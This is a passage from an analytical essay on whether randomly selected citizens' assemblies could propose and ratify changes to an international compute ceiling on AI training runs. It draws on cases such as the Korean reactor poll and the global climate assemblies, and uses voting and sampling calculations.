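Politicians chose the questions for the other assemblies, a weakness that Ostbelgien's citizens' council avoids by choosing the questions itself. A similar council for the ceiling could ask for a review when algorithms improved, even if every government wanted to avoid the subject. But Ostbelgien has only about 80,000 inhabitants and its parliament has limited powers, so its experience is weak evidence of whether powerful governments would tolerate such a council.

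### Who writes the final text

A treaty could forbid the ratifier to change the assembly's text. That would prevent the kind of dilution seen in France, but it would also preserve mistakes in the text. If an amendment exempted "medical models", a company might claim the exemption for a general-purpose system that a few hospitals used. Lawyers and engineers should be able to spot such gaps before a guardian starts applying the amendment.

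They could suggest corrections that take effect only if the assembly approves them. Since most assemblies disband, a permanent council like Ostbelgien's could approve minor corrections and call the members back for major ones. Governments that wanted a different amendment could put their version to the vote beside the original, which would at least make it obvious that they had removed the inspectors. If the public ratifies amendments, the assembly should also write the ballot question, so that a government could not reword it between votes as British Columbia's did.

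### What a high threshold protects

In British Columbia's 2005 referendum, 57.7% of voters supported replacing first past the post with the single transferable vote (STV), short of the 60% required. If the province had already used STV, the 42.3% who opposed it would also have fallen short of the 60% needed to remove it. The threshold protected first past the post only because it was the existing system.

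A high threshold would likewise protect the existing ceiling, whether or not it is a good one. Suppose 58% of the ratifiers want a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP and 42% want 10²⁴. Under a 60% rule, whichever number is already in the mandate will stay. If 10²⁴ is dangerous and already in force, the supermajority rule, which people often defend as a precaution, would keep it in place.

None of Ireland's three successful amendments would have passed under the common two-thirds rule, though the abortion amendment came within 0.3 percentage points. Delay is also a problem when a limit is too loose. The abortion amendment took 13 months from the assembly's vote to the referendum, and the marriage amendment took about 25. At the rate of algorithmic improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve after 13 months what had once taken about three times as much computation,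 and after 25 months what had taken about ten times as much.

One remedy is to require two-thirds for a relaxation and a simple majority for a tightening. The mandate would then have to define the two. A workable definition of a relaxation is any amendment that permits a training run the mandate previously prohibited. An amendment that cut the general ceiling to 10²³ but allowed medical models 10²⁵ would need two-thirds. If its supporters had only a simple majority, they could split it in two and pass the cut.

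A drawback of unequal thresholds is that 51% of ratifiers could lower the ceiling to 10²³ after a frightening incident, and 34% could then keep it there permanently, even if the incident turned out to be unrelated to large training runs. One remedy would be for cuts passed by a simple majority to expire after a few years unless ratifiers renewed them. This would bring back some of the danger of a loose ceiling, but only after most ratifiers had declined to keep the cut in a new vote.

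### Whether the ratifier must vote

British Columbia passed a law setting the date and terms of its referendum before the campaign on the assembly's proposal began. The Irish government promised only to respond, and no court could enforce Macron's promise. A duty to respond would be too weak for the ceiling, because a government that benefits from the existing limit could spend years studying a proposal.

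A treaty that set a deadline for a vote would also have to specify what happens if the ratifier misses it. If the proposal lapses, its opponents can win by stalling, but if it takes effect, the assembly has in practice ratified its own amendment. The treaty could let proposals to relax limits lapse and have proposals to tighten them take effect for a limited time, much like the thirty-day emergency power in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Any government that disliked a temporary limit could end it by persuading the ratifier to vote.

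## Can lay people judge catastrophic technical risk?

A guaranteed vote on an assembly's proposal would do harm if the assembly had badly misjudged the danger. Members deciding whether to raise the ceiling from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP would hear experts disagree about the risks of larger training runs. Even if members left the risk estimates to experts, as Xiyue proposes, they would still have to decide which experts to believe. The closest tests of this ability concern nuclear reactors, nuclear waste and genome editing.

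### What a deliberative poll can show

Much of the evidence comes from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then invite the same people to spend a weekend together. Participants read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups with trained moderators, and put questions to experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the original survey again. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, in *Considered Opinions*, describe the first such poll, in Manchester in 1994, at which 301 people discussed crime. Organisers have since held more than 150, according to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*

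Participants' opinions might change between the two surveys because of the deliberation weekend or because of the news. The best studies therefore give the same surveys to a control group of similar people who do not deliberate. If support for a higher ceiling rose from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 45% in the control group, the weekend would account for about 10 of the 15 points.

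A 2021 American poll on climate and energy, which covered nuclear power among many other subjects, used this design. CA FWD's *Deliberative Approach to Energy and Climate Challenges* reports that 962 people answered 72 questions before and after discussing them online in 104 small groups. A control group of 671 changed little by comparison, so the deliberation probably caused most of the change in participants' answers. According to Stanford University's *America in One Room Climate and Energy*, the organisers said that participants return to their old opinions "to some degree" once they are back among their usual company. An assembly's majority for a new ceiling could therefore shrink before the ratifiers vote.

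Participants in these polls learn. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, report that average gains of around 10% on factual questions are extremely common. In an Australian poll on becoming a republic, the share who knew how the prime minister could remove a president rose from 16% to 73%. Participants who finished best informed also accounted for a disproportionate share of the change in opinion, which suggests that information changed minds more than social pressure did. However, Fishkin is not a neutral judge of his own method, and Rethink Priorities' *Deliberation may improve decision-making* warns that studies finding no effect may have gone unpublished. It found no systematic reviews of the research.

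Stanford University presents the final opinions as those the public would reach if it were better informed. Even if they are, an informed public can still be wrong. The knowledge questions also have known answers. In a 2020 Korean deliberation on spent nuclear fuel, correct answers to a question about energy imports rose from 48.2% to 68.5%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal"*. Somebody could learn how much energy Korea imports and still have no idea how likely a waste store is to leak.

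### South Korea's unfinished reactors

The case most like a decision on the ceiling is a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned on phasing out nuclear power, and he halted work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They were 28.8% complete and had already cost $1.4 billion. After an outcry, he set up the poll and promised to respect the result, Aju Business Daily reported.

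Part of the dispute was about a possible catastrophe. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) cites an environmental group's claim that the reactors could withstand earthquakes only up to magnitude 6.9, when the country might experience one of 7.5. A magnitude 7.5 earthquake releases about eight times as much energy as one of 6.9. The government had also licensed the reactors without a proper geological study of the site.

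According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, the organisers surveyed 20,000 people, of whom 5,981 were interested in taking part. They drew 500 of these by lot, matched on sex, age and attitude to the reactors, and 471 stayed to the end. The participants studied a 70-page sourcebook and watched video lectures for about a month. Each side had written its own chapter, and half the copies had the two chapters in reverse order. A panel of experts checked the numbers, but nobody reviewed the other arguments. The participants then met for three days in October.

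*A Study on the deliberative poll in decision making process* (Kim, Lee and Lim, 2018) reports that participants' average score on a knowledge test rose from 2.8 to 6.0. Participants also noticed when experts evaded their questions, and complained of distorted and late answers. The staff then told the experts to keep each answer within ten lines and name their sources. Such scrutiny would be useful in a dispute about training runs, where most assembly members could not check the calculations themselves.

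In the final survey, 59.5% of participants wanted to finish the reactors. Support had grown in every age group, fastest among people in their twenties and thirties, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. But participants rated safety the most important consideration, at 6.7 out of 7, and 53.2% wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in the long run. Moon accepted both recommendations.

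*Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea* (Isozaki, 2018) suggests that the two answers fit together because renewable energy could not yet replace the reactors. On this reading, people who had been undecided chose what seemed practical. There were enough of them to matter, since *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation* (Kim, Lee and Ngumo, 2019) reports about 130 undecided people before the three-day meeting and about 13 after it. It also found that people who gave more weight to stable, cheap electricity tended to vote for the reactors, while those who gave more weight to safety and the environment tended to vote against them. The vote therefore reflected priorities as well as beliefs about accidents.

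### What moved the Korean participants

Korea's organisers designed the poll without consulting Fishkin and did not survey a control group. They also broadcast debates on national television, so some of the change in opinion might have happened without the meeting. The format seems to have mattered too. *Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes* found that small-group discussion had an especially strong influence on whether people changed their minds. Television debates moved participants towards stopping construction and debates between experts moved them towards resuming it, so a different mix of debates might have produced a different majority.

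Participants may also have been influenced by what they heard last. In *Compensation to Local Residents*, Kim and Yim (2018) examined written answers about what the government should do after the decision. Many participants wanted help for people living near the plant, a subject that had taken up about five seconds of the online lectures. An opponent of the reactors had spoken about it movingly just before the final survey. Kim and Yim, both nuclear engineers, conclude that this speech biased the answers, but the speaker may simply have raised a neglected problem that participants thought important. In either case, the speech cannot explain the main result, because the speaker opposed the reactors and most participants supported them.

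*How deliberation changes public opinions on nuclear energy* (2020) found that learning deepened political divisions over the issue. Participants may have accepted the facts that suited their politics, or they may have come to understand which policy fitted what they already cared about, which would be a good outcome. Fishkin and Luskin report a similar pattern elsewhere, in which people's values predicted their policy views better after deliberation than before. An assembly on the ceiling could therefore end up more divided than it began, even if every member fully understood the evidence.

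Both camps complained about the information. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017) said that supporters of the reactors had raised 19 factual objections to their opponents' chapter. By its count, opponents corrected two passages, added the objection as a note to five, and left the other 12 unchanged. After the vote, a member of an environmental group blamed the government for doing too little to offset an imbalance of power and knowledge between the two camps.

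### South Australia's waste jury

In 2016 a citizens' jury in South Australia considered whether the state should store other countries' nuclear waste. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, had recommended pursuing the idea as a business. Green's *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan* puts the planned imports at 138,000 tonnes of high-level waste, plus a large volume of less radioactive material. About 350 jurors met for six days over three weekends and heard from Aboriginal representatives and specialists in safety, economics and the environment. Two-thirds concluded that the state should not pursue the plan under any circumstances, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*.

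Before the jury's last weekend, World Nuclear News, the nuclear industry's news service, had already complained in *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* that the selection of jurors favoured people who had opted in. Korea's participants were also volunteers, but the organisers had chosen them so that their attitudes towards the reactors matched the public's.

The two bodies answered different questions, so their verdicts are not opposite judgements of the same danger. The Koreans were deciding whether to complete half-finished reactors that would supply their own electricity, while the Australians were deciding whether to start a business importing nuclear waste. Since 59.5% of the Koreans voted for the reactors and 53.2% voted for less nuclear power, at least 12.7% must have voted for both. Those people could have voted with the Australian majority without changing their minds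 about nuclear safety.

Trust probably explains some of the difference. Korea's organisers kept energy experts and interested parties off the committee that ran the poll, and let both sides reject candidates for it. In South Australia, the jurors' report showed a lack of faith in the royal commission's concept, according to InDaily's *Nuclear citizens' jury* (2016). The jurors questioned its economic forecasts and objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented. People who cannot check a safety estimate have good reason to ask whether they trust whoever produced it, but a vote decided by distrust is weak evidence about the risk itself.

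Neither government got the answer it seemed to want. Moon had opposed the reactors, and Green, an anti-nuclear campaigner, saw the Australian jury as the government's attempt to "manufacture support" for the waste plan. This is mildly reassuring for an assembly on the ceiling, because its convener would not necessarily control its verdict.

Japan is a closer comparison with Korea. In August 2012, seventeen months after the Fukushima disaster began, its government held a two-day deliberative poll on energy policy. According to *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014), Fishkin called it the first that any government had commissioned before a national decision. Matsui (2020) reports in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy* that support for abolishing nuclear power increased significantly. Matsui adds that Japan's sample was much less representative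 than Korea's, that interested parties did not take part in the process, and that the Japanese government was less committed to following the result. The same method can therefore move opinion either way on the same technology, although most Korean participants also wanted less nuclear power eventually.

These cases differ in too many ways to separate the effects of values, evidence and trust. Researchers could separate these effects by giving the same amendment to several assemblies drawn from the same population and changing only the convener or only the briefing. If assemblies with the same briefing reached opposite verdicts under different conveners, trust would be the likely cause.

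In the Korean case, critics of Moon's decision stressed the money already spent on the reactors. An AI company could put similar pressure on an assembly by building a huge data centre before asking for a higher ceiling, then telling the members that a refusal would waste billions of dollars. A treaty might reduce this pressure by making companies apply before they build.

The size of a majority matters as well. If the 471 Koreans had been a simple random sample, the margin of error on their 59.5% majority would have been about 4 points, so most informed Koreans would probably have agreed with them. The same result from 100 people would have a margin of nearly 10 points, which is too wide to be sure of a majority. Under DemocracyNext's threshold of 75–80%, neither the Korean nor the Australian majority would have been large enough to make a recommendation.

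### Genome editing and everyday AI

In 2022 a British citizens' jury spent four days on whether the law should ever allow doctors to edit the genes of human embryos. All 21 members had personal experience of genetic conditions, and most wanted the government to consider changing the law for serious ones. They knew what these diseases do to families, which a specialist in gene editing may not. That knowledge helped them weigh the benefits, but they could not work out from it how often editing would damage an embryo.

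Limiting membership to people with a direct interest in the outcome would be harder to defend for an assembly on the ceiling. Patients who might gain from a larger medical model could reasonably accept a risk to themselves, but a catastrophic training run would also kill people who had nothing to gain from it. An assembly could hear from patients as witnesses and still draw its members from everyone.

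In 2026, an assembly on AI in Snohomish County, Washington, brought together 40 residents, who made 35 recommendations about the everyday use of AI by government. Residents can judge from their experience with government offices whether they would want a machine to answer their questions, but they have no such experience of a system trained with ten times the computing power that the ceiling allows. The Odyssean Institute's British assembly is a closer match because it followed work by experts on AI risk.

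Even research on deliberation about the very distant future has used more familiar subjects. A Japanese project recorded in the grants database KAKEN studied how randomly chosen citizens could help govern extremely long-term risks such as radioactive waste, but its mock jury discussed decarbonisation and quality of life. The researchers concluded that public deliberation could help in several ways. However, a jury discussing decarbonisation and quality of life does not have to estimate the chance of something unprecedented.

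### Experts who could not persuade each other

Lay members' difficulties matter less if experts share them. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For several months, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made predictions, argued about them in teams and revised them, with prizes for accuracy and persuasive reasoning. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%.

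Debate hardly narrowed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. If the acceptable-risk threshold were 1%, the experts' median estimate would be above it and the superforecasters' below it. The Institute's 2023 project with sceptics and people worried about AI also ended with the two sides far apart, although the participants had weeks to study each other's reasons. An assembly is unlikely to settle in four days a disagreement that these people could not settle in months.

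Disagreement among experts does not make lay members their equals. Superforecasters have a record of good prediction that people chosen by lot lack. But the tournament weakens the claim that a panel of experts would give the right number. *Why deliberative polling?*, a Korea JoongAng Daily opinion piece about the Korean reactors, argued for consulting the public on different grounds, asking whose values technocrats would use if they decided alone. That argument would hold even if the experts agreed, but it supports letting an assembly decide which risks are acceptable, not how large they are.

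An assembly that cannot resolve a disagreement could still ask each side what evidence would change its mind, and propose that nobody raise the ceiling until researchers have looked for that evidence. Members would need to understand the dispute well enough to notice an evasive answer, as the Korean participants did.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each member of a group votes for it with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For 101 members, the chance of a correct majority is the sum

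Σ C(101, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 101,

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k members are right. With p = 55%, the sum is about 84%. A hundred and one people who are only slightly better than a coin toss can therefore be quite reliable together.

Assembly members, however, all read the same briefing. Suppose it misleads everyone in 10% of cases, and in those cases lowers each member's accuracy from 55% to 45%. The votes are independent within each case, but everyone is more likely to be wrong at the same time. When the briefing misleads them, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time. Its overall accuracy is therefore

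0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 16%,

or just over 77%. Adding members helps only up to a point.

| Members | Right if the briefing never misleads | Right if it misleads in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 54% |
| 101 | 84% | 77% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 89.9% |

The shared error lowers an individual's chance of being right by one percentage point and the larger assembly's by ten. Adding members cannot raise the assembly's chance above 90%, because a very large group is almost certain to be wrong whenever the briefing misleads it. With 1,001 members, the chance of a correct majority in those cases is below 0.1%.

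Several assemblies could do better than one large one if their briefings failed independently. If nine assemblies of 101 people were each right just over 77% of the time, a majority of them would be right about 97% of the time. The same 909 people in a single assembly would be right just under 90% of the time. In practice the nine briefings would draw on much of the same research, so some errors would affect them all.

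Discussion also makes votes less independent. Suppose it raised each person's accuracy from 55% to 60%, but everyone at a table came to vote the same way. The majority of eleven tables would then be right about 75% of the time, less often than the majority of 101 people voting separately at 55% accuracy. The effect is probably smaller in a real assembly. Fishkin and Luskin found that only about half of small groups moved further in the direction they already leaned. Discussion might also improve accuracy by much more than five points, for instance if one member spotted an error in the briefing and told the rest.

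Condorcet's jury theorem applies only to questions with a right answer, such as whether a training run's risk is above 0.1%, and not to how much risk people should accept. If each member has only a 45% chance of being right, a larger group's majority is more likely to be wrong. Nobody knows whether people chosen by lot are right about catastrophic risks more than half the time, so it is unclear whether a larger assembly would help.

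### Disasters that have never happened

Nuclear risk is comparatively easy to judge because reactors have failed before. People who argued about Shin-Kori could study Chernobyl and Fukushima, and seismologists have records of many earthquakes. No AI training run has caused a global catastrophe, so nobody can compare predictions of one with past disasters.

A long period without a disaster would be weak evidence about which expert's risk estimate is right. Suppose one expert puts the risk of disaster from a higher ceiling at 0.1% a year, another puts it at 0.01%, and an assembly considers them equally likely to be right. The probability of thirty years without a disaster is about 97.0% under the first estimate and 99.7% under the second. After thirty safe years, the assembly should therefore raise the probability that the second expert is right only from 50% to 50.7%.

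The ceiling's record is even less informative about the risk of extinction, because only survivors could review it. They would find no extinctions whether the risk had been tiny or large.

Forecasters can still build a record on smaller questions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-term predictions and found that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given AI about a 2% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts about 9%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. But people who had given high estimates of existential risk were no more or less accurate on these questions than those who had given low ones, so an assembly could not have used the results to decide whom to believe about extinction.

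An assembly could respond by proposing smaller steps. Instead of raising the ceiling to 10²⁵, it might propose 2 × 10²⁴ for two years and ask each expert to predict beforehand what the new models could do. Members would learn from the results which experts understood the technology, and they could lower the ceiling again if the models proved more capable than expected. This works only if danger grows gradually enough to give a warning. If models became uncontrollable suddenly at some unknown scale, each safe step would make the next one look safer than it was.

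## Can one assembly speak for the world?

The Korean and Australian panels advised on reactors and waste in their own countries. A guardian's ceiling would bind everyone, so an assembly proposing changes to it would need members from around the world. Organisers have twice convened such an assembly online, in 2021 and 2026. Both dealt with climate change, and neither had the right to put a proposal to a vote of governments.

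### A lottery over the map

The 2021 Global Assembly asked how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. Civil society groups ran it without a commission from any government and planned to present the results at COP26, that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow. They wanted to build citizens' power independently of institutions, according to an account published by the Carnegie Endowment (2023).

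No register of the world's population exists, so the organisers of the Global Assembly selected locations first and then people. In July 2021 an algorithm picked 100 points on the map, favouring areas with more people. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, an evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), reports that the points fell in 49 countries. China and India got 18 each and the United States got five. Ethiopia, with 1.5% of the world's people, got one, as did Singapore, with 0.07%. No point fell in Haiti, the Bahamas or the Pacific islands, which are among the places most affected by climate change.

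A local organisation near each point, known as a community host, recruited a handful of candidates. A second lottery then chose one person per point from this pool of 675, so that the 100 members closely matched the world's population on gender, age, education and opinion about climate change. Half the members were women, and 32% answered no when asked whether climate change is a global crisis, against a target of 33%.

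Recruitment by the hosts was much less random than either lottery. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a host and a recruit, but some members knew their hosts from language courses or from work in civil society. The pandemic ruled out knocking on doors in many communities, and one host in a Latin American city thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street. Curato and colleagues point out that in a close-knit community the host will know everybody. The danger for an assembly on the ceiling is that people who know campaigners may share their views on technology, which quotas for age or education would not reveal.

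### Sixty-eight hours online

The members met for 68 hours between 7 October and 18 December 2021, and 98 of the 100 stayed to the end, according to the Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly*. They spent most of that time in groups of four to six. Each member received $600, and the hosts arranged internet access, equipment and interpretation. One woman in South America rode twelve kilometres by motorbike to join from the next village, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

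The members spoke at least 13 languages, and 64% needed a translator because the organisers used English as the common language. Some translators condensed a long story into one sentence. A member who understood Hindi heard a translator give opinions that the speaker had not expressed. Several members who spoke no English felt intimidated and thought that English speakers dominated the discussion. Poor translation would do more harm in a debate about the ceiling, because members could vote for a mistranslated exemption without understanding it.

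Curato and colleagues found that members learned a lot but deliberated little. Many treated the facilitator as a teacher and repeated what the briefing said. They also avoided disagreement. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to bring up a Chinese-owned coal plant on their island, but kept quiet for fear of offending a Chinese member of the group. Landemore and Tang hope that a world assembly could reassure states that suspect each other's motives in the AI race, but it could hardly do so if members avoided discussing those motives out of politeness.

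Members had some control over the text they produced. Notetakers recorded comments in 20 online rooms, and four editors and a coordinator merged similar ideas into a draft. The draft then went back to the rooms for more comments. Members voted on each statement, and every statement won a simple majority on the first vote, according to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*. The editors decided which ideas belonged together, but kept a record linking each merged statement to the original comments. The discussion behind the text was weaker. For example, members called for laws against ecocide without looking closely at how such laws would work.

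The Global Assembly's *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth* has seven statements. Among other things, it calls on governments to enforce the Paris Agreement, divide responsibility according to countries' means and past contributions, and add a right to a healthy environment to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. None of the statements contains a number or a deadline, and an amendment to the ceiling would need at least a number.

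### Little effect on negotiators

The members approved an interim declaration on 30 October, and it was presented at COP26 two days later. They approved the final version in December, after the conference ended. The UN Secretary-General and the president of COP26 both praised the assembly, and it got a place at five events in the zone reserved for accredited participants. But Curato and colleagues found little evidence that the assembly influenced global climate policy.

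They give several reasons. No government had agreed beforehand to consider the results. The question was so broad that the answers did not match any item under negotiation. The organisers knew more about running assemblies than about climate diplomacy, and some of them, expecting institutions to ignore the recommendations, concentrated on publicity.

The evaluators had ties to the project. Curato had chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, and the research centre that led the evaluation was a founding partner. They also chose to interview mainly disadvantaged members, so their report may overstate how common the practical difficulties were. Their verdict on influence is more credible because it was unfavourable to a project they had helped.

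Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence*, describe the problem as one of coupling, or how closely an assembly connects with other institutions. Officials can ignore an assembly that has no such connection, or take over one that is connected too tightly. Research on an Australian citizens' panel on energy suggests that organisers can design the connection and should make it run in both directions. A treaty on the ceiling could do this by requiring governments to vote on each proposal and explain any rejection to the assembly, but giving them no say in its members or agenda.

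### A second assembly and COP31

The next worldwide assembly had a government's support. International IDEA reports that in the final days of COP30, the 2025 climate conference in Brazil, the assembly's supporters launched a Citizens' Track through which it would contribute to the UN climate talks. *People in the Lead*, the Global Citizens' Assembly's announcement of the launch event, said that Brazil's COP30 presidency would invite the assembly to report back at COP31.

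Between January and March 2026, 105 people met online for 42 hours to discuss how the world should grow, share, eat and use food as the climate changes. According to Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly*, the lottery for locations favoured populous areas, but the organisers adjusted it to cap the number of members from any country or UN region, include at least 60 countries and give people in the most climate-vulnerable countries a slightly better chance of selection.

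The members agreed on 22 "Calls to Action". One call, that at least three-quarters of farm subsidies should reward sustainable practice, is more precise than anything in the 2021 declaration. Rich Wilson, one of the organisers, writes in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026) that every call had at least 85% support. Support for phasing down industrial animal farming and protecting forests rose by 29 percentage points during the assembly. Wilson mentions no control group, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from deliberation.

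Every call would have passed DemocracyNext's threshold of 75–80%. Members of a worldwide assembly can therefore largely agree, at least on recommendations that nobody has to carry out. They might agree less readily on an amendment that a guardian would enforce.

The organisers presented the calls at London Climate Action Week in June 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. Paul (2026) reports in *No Antalya Pact, but Some Signs of Progress Emerge from COP31* that governments left COP31 in November without agreeing on its main text, the Antalya Pact, because they were deeply divided over fossil fuels and climate finance. An official invitation can get an assembly a hearing, but governments may still disagree with one another. If a change to the ceiling needed consensus among states, a popular proposal could fail in the same way.

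### Larger samples

Other organisers have gathered far more people and given them less time together.

| Project | Participants | Countries | How they deliberated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 | 49 | 68 hours, across borders |
| Global Assembly, 2026 | 105 | At least 60 | 42 hours, across borders |
| World Wide Views, 2015 | 10,000 | 76 | One day, in separate national debates |
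| Meta's forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 | 32 | Online, in small groups |

The Danish Board of Technology, which involves the public in decisions about technology, coordinated World Wide Views. The 2015 round, held before the Paris climate summit, averaged about 130 participants per country. It could show how opinion differed between countries, and people could speak their own languages. However, participants talked only to their compatriots. In a similar exercise on the ceiling, Americans and Chinese would each discuss what the other country might do without asking anyone from it.

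Meta's 2022 forum dealt with bullying and harassment in virtual reality. The company held two more forums in 2023 and 2024, both on generative AI and each with over 1,000 people from several countries. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), including Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, wrote up results for Stanford University in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. The generative AI forums collected opinions on matters such as whether chatbots should be open with users and what data they should keep. They show that a large company can organise deliberation across countries, but measuring opinions is very different from drafting an amendment.

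Newer plans focus on where an assembly on AI would fit into existing institutions. Connected by Data's *Global citizen deliberation on artificial intelligence*, based on interviews and workshops in mid-2024, sets out five templates. In one, citizens would review AI summits and scientific reports, a role similar to the one Xiyue favours. Another is an independent global assembly, which would be better placed to propose an amendment that governments did not want to discuss.

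Connected by Data also runs the interim secretariat of the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign separate from the one launched at COP30. Its supporters include the Odyssean Institute and the organisers of the global assemblies. They published a whitepaper in July 2026, recommended ways to include citizens in the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and began designing a toolkit for local assemblies in September. The whitepaper's summary, the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, argues that AI governance will lack legitimacy and may provoke a backlash unless people across the world help to shape it. The campaign is trying to get citizens a hearing in international talks, which is much less than a right to propose binding rules.

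### Landemore's plan to start with chatbots

An assembly that takes a year to organise may be too slow if AI advances quickly. Landemore would therefore begin with a consultation in which AI models ask people what they want from the technology, what it should never do and who should govern it. OpenAI, Google and Meta can each reach about a billion people a month through their assistants. Within months, the models would turn the answers into an interim global constitution for AI.

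People would then discuss and correct the draft in live online meetings with AI facilitators. If time allowed, countries would hold local and national assemblies, ideally with referendums, and send the results to a final global assembly, which the United Nations might convene. Each stage could replace the text from the one before, so the world would have some agreed text even if time ran out before the later stages.

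In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week, which is some evidence that the consultation is feasible. But a large group of respondents is not necessarily representative. A service with a billion users reaches about one person in eight. Suppose that 61% of its users want a higher ceiling and only 37% of everyone else does. Worldwide support is then 40%, but consulting every user would give a figure of 61%. A random sample of 1,000 people worldwide would come much closer to 40%.

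Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy even if the models were unbiased. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the texts. This is a fair defence of a provisional statement of principles, but not of using the first draft to raise the technology limit, because nobody could correct the text after a catastrophe.

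She would also report the results by region, so that a Western emphasis on privacy and precaution did not obscure a greater interest in development in Africa and India. Regional results would help an assembly understand why people disagree about the ceiling. But the concluding assembly would still have to choose a single number, because a ceiling that varied by region would let companies train their largest models wherever it was highest.

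### What a sample of 100 can miss

Suppose that organisers could overcome every practical problem, draw members at random from the whole of humanity and persuade everyone they picked to take part. A group that makes up 1% of the world's people, roughly the share of Iran, Turkey or Germany, would have no member in an assembly of 100 with a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

There is another 37% chance that the group would have exactly one member. In an assembly of 1,000, the chance that it would have no members is about 0.004%.

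Quotas can guarantee seats to a few such groups, but an assembly of 100 cannot include someone from each of the 193 member states of the United Nations. A missing group loses only about one vote, which would rarely change a decision. Losing the group's knowledge matters more, because the other members may not realise that a proposed exemption would be useless to hospitals where that group lives. Witnesses could fill some of these gaps if the organisers knew which groups were missing.

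The vote itself is also subject to chance. Suppose that 40% of the world's people would favour raising the ceiling to 10²⁵ FLOP if they had heard the evidence. The probability that at least 51 members of a random assembly of 100 would favour it is

Σ C(100, k) 0.4ᵏ 0.6¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 51 to 100,

which is about 1.7%. For a single decision, most people would probably accept that risk of error.

A permanent mandate, however, would face the same proposal again and again. If 100 assemblies considered it, each drawn independently, the chance that at least one would produce a majority is

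1 − (1 − 0.0168)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 82%.

With one assembly a year, the chance that at least one would propose the change would reach one half after 41 years, even though most of humanity opposed it throughout. Requiring a second assembly to confirm the proposal makes this rare, and a two-thirds rule or a much larger assembly makes the chance negligible.

| Rule | Chance per proposal | Chance of at least one success in 100 proposals |
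|---|---|---|
| 100 members, simple majority | 1.7% | 82% |
| 100 members, confirmed by a second 100 | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| 100 members, two-thirds | 1 in 22 million | 1 in 220,000 |
| 1,000 members, simple majority | Below 1 in 10 billion | Below 1 in 100 million |

Holding repeated assemblies is more dangerous when they can relax limits than when they can tighten them. If an unlucky draw produced a majority that lowered the ceiling by mistake, a later assembly could propose raising it again, but a relaxation that led to extinction would need to pass only once. A company that wanted a higher ceiling could keep asking until a favourable group was drawn. This is a strong reason to separate proposing from ratifying. An assembly that did both could change the ceiling because of one unlucky draw, whereas separate ratifiers could reject its proposal.

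The calculation assumes that opinion stays the same for all 100 proposals and that members decide independently, but real members influence one another. If the 100 members sat in 20 rooms of five, as in 2021, and everyone in a room came to vote the same way, the chance of a false majority would rise from 1.7% to about 13%. Over five such assemblies, the chance of at least one false majority would be about even.

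A larger assembly is also less useful when opinion is almost evenly split. If 48% of the world favoured a change, an assembly of 1,000 would still produce a majority for it about 10% of the time, so at least one false majority in 100 attempts would be almost certain. A two-thirds rule with only 100 members would reduce that risk to about 1%, but it would also block popular changes. If 60% of the world wanted a higher ceiling, an assembly of 100 would reach two-thirds only about 9% of the time. Blocking popular changes is easier to justify for relaxations than for tightenings, so the assembly could use the same unequal thresholds as the ratifier.

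### Resembling the world and acting for it

The 2021 declaration opens by saying that a lottery had selected the assembly's members "to represent the interests of the citizens". The organisers' glossary instead says that the members "represented only themselves" but together approximated a sample of humanity. A good sample can show what the world's people might think after studying a question, but that doesn't mean those people have allowed the sample to act for them.

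An assembly can accurately reflect the world's views without having the authority to act on them. Even a perfectly accurate opinion poll showing that voters regret electing the present government would not entitle anyone to remove it before the next election. Likewise, an assembly of a million people would have almost no sampling error, but no more authority over the ceiling than an assembly of 100. People also cannot authorise a body they don't know exists, and a member from Latin America told the evaluators that people in their community had heard of neither COP26 nor the Global Assembly.

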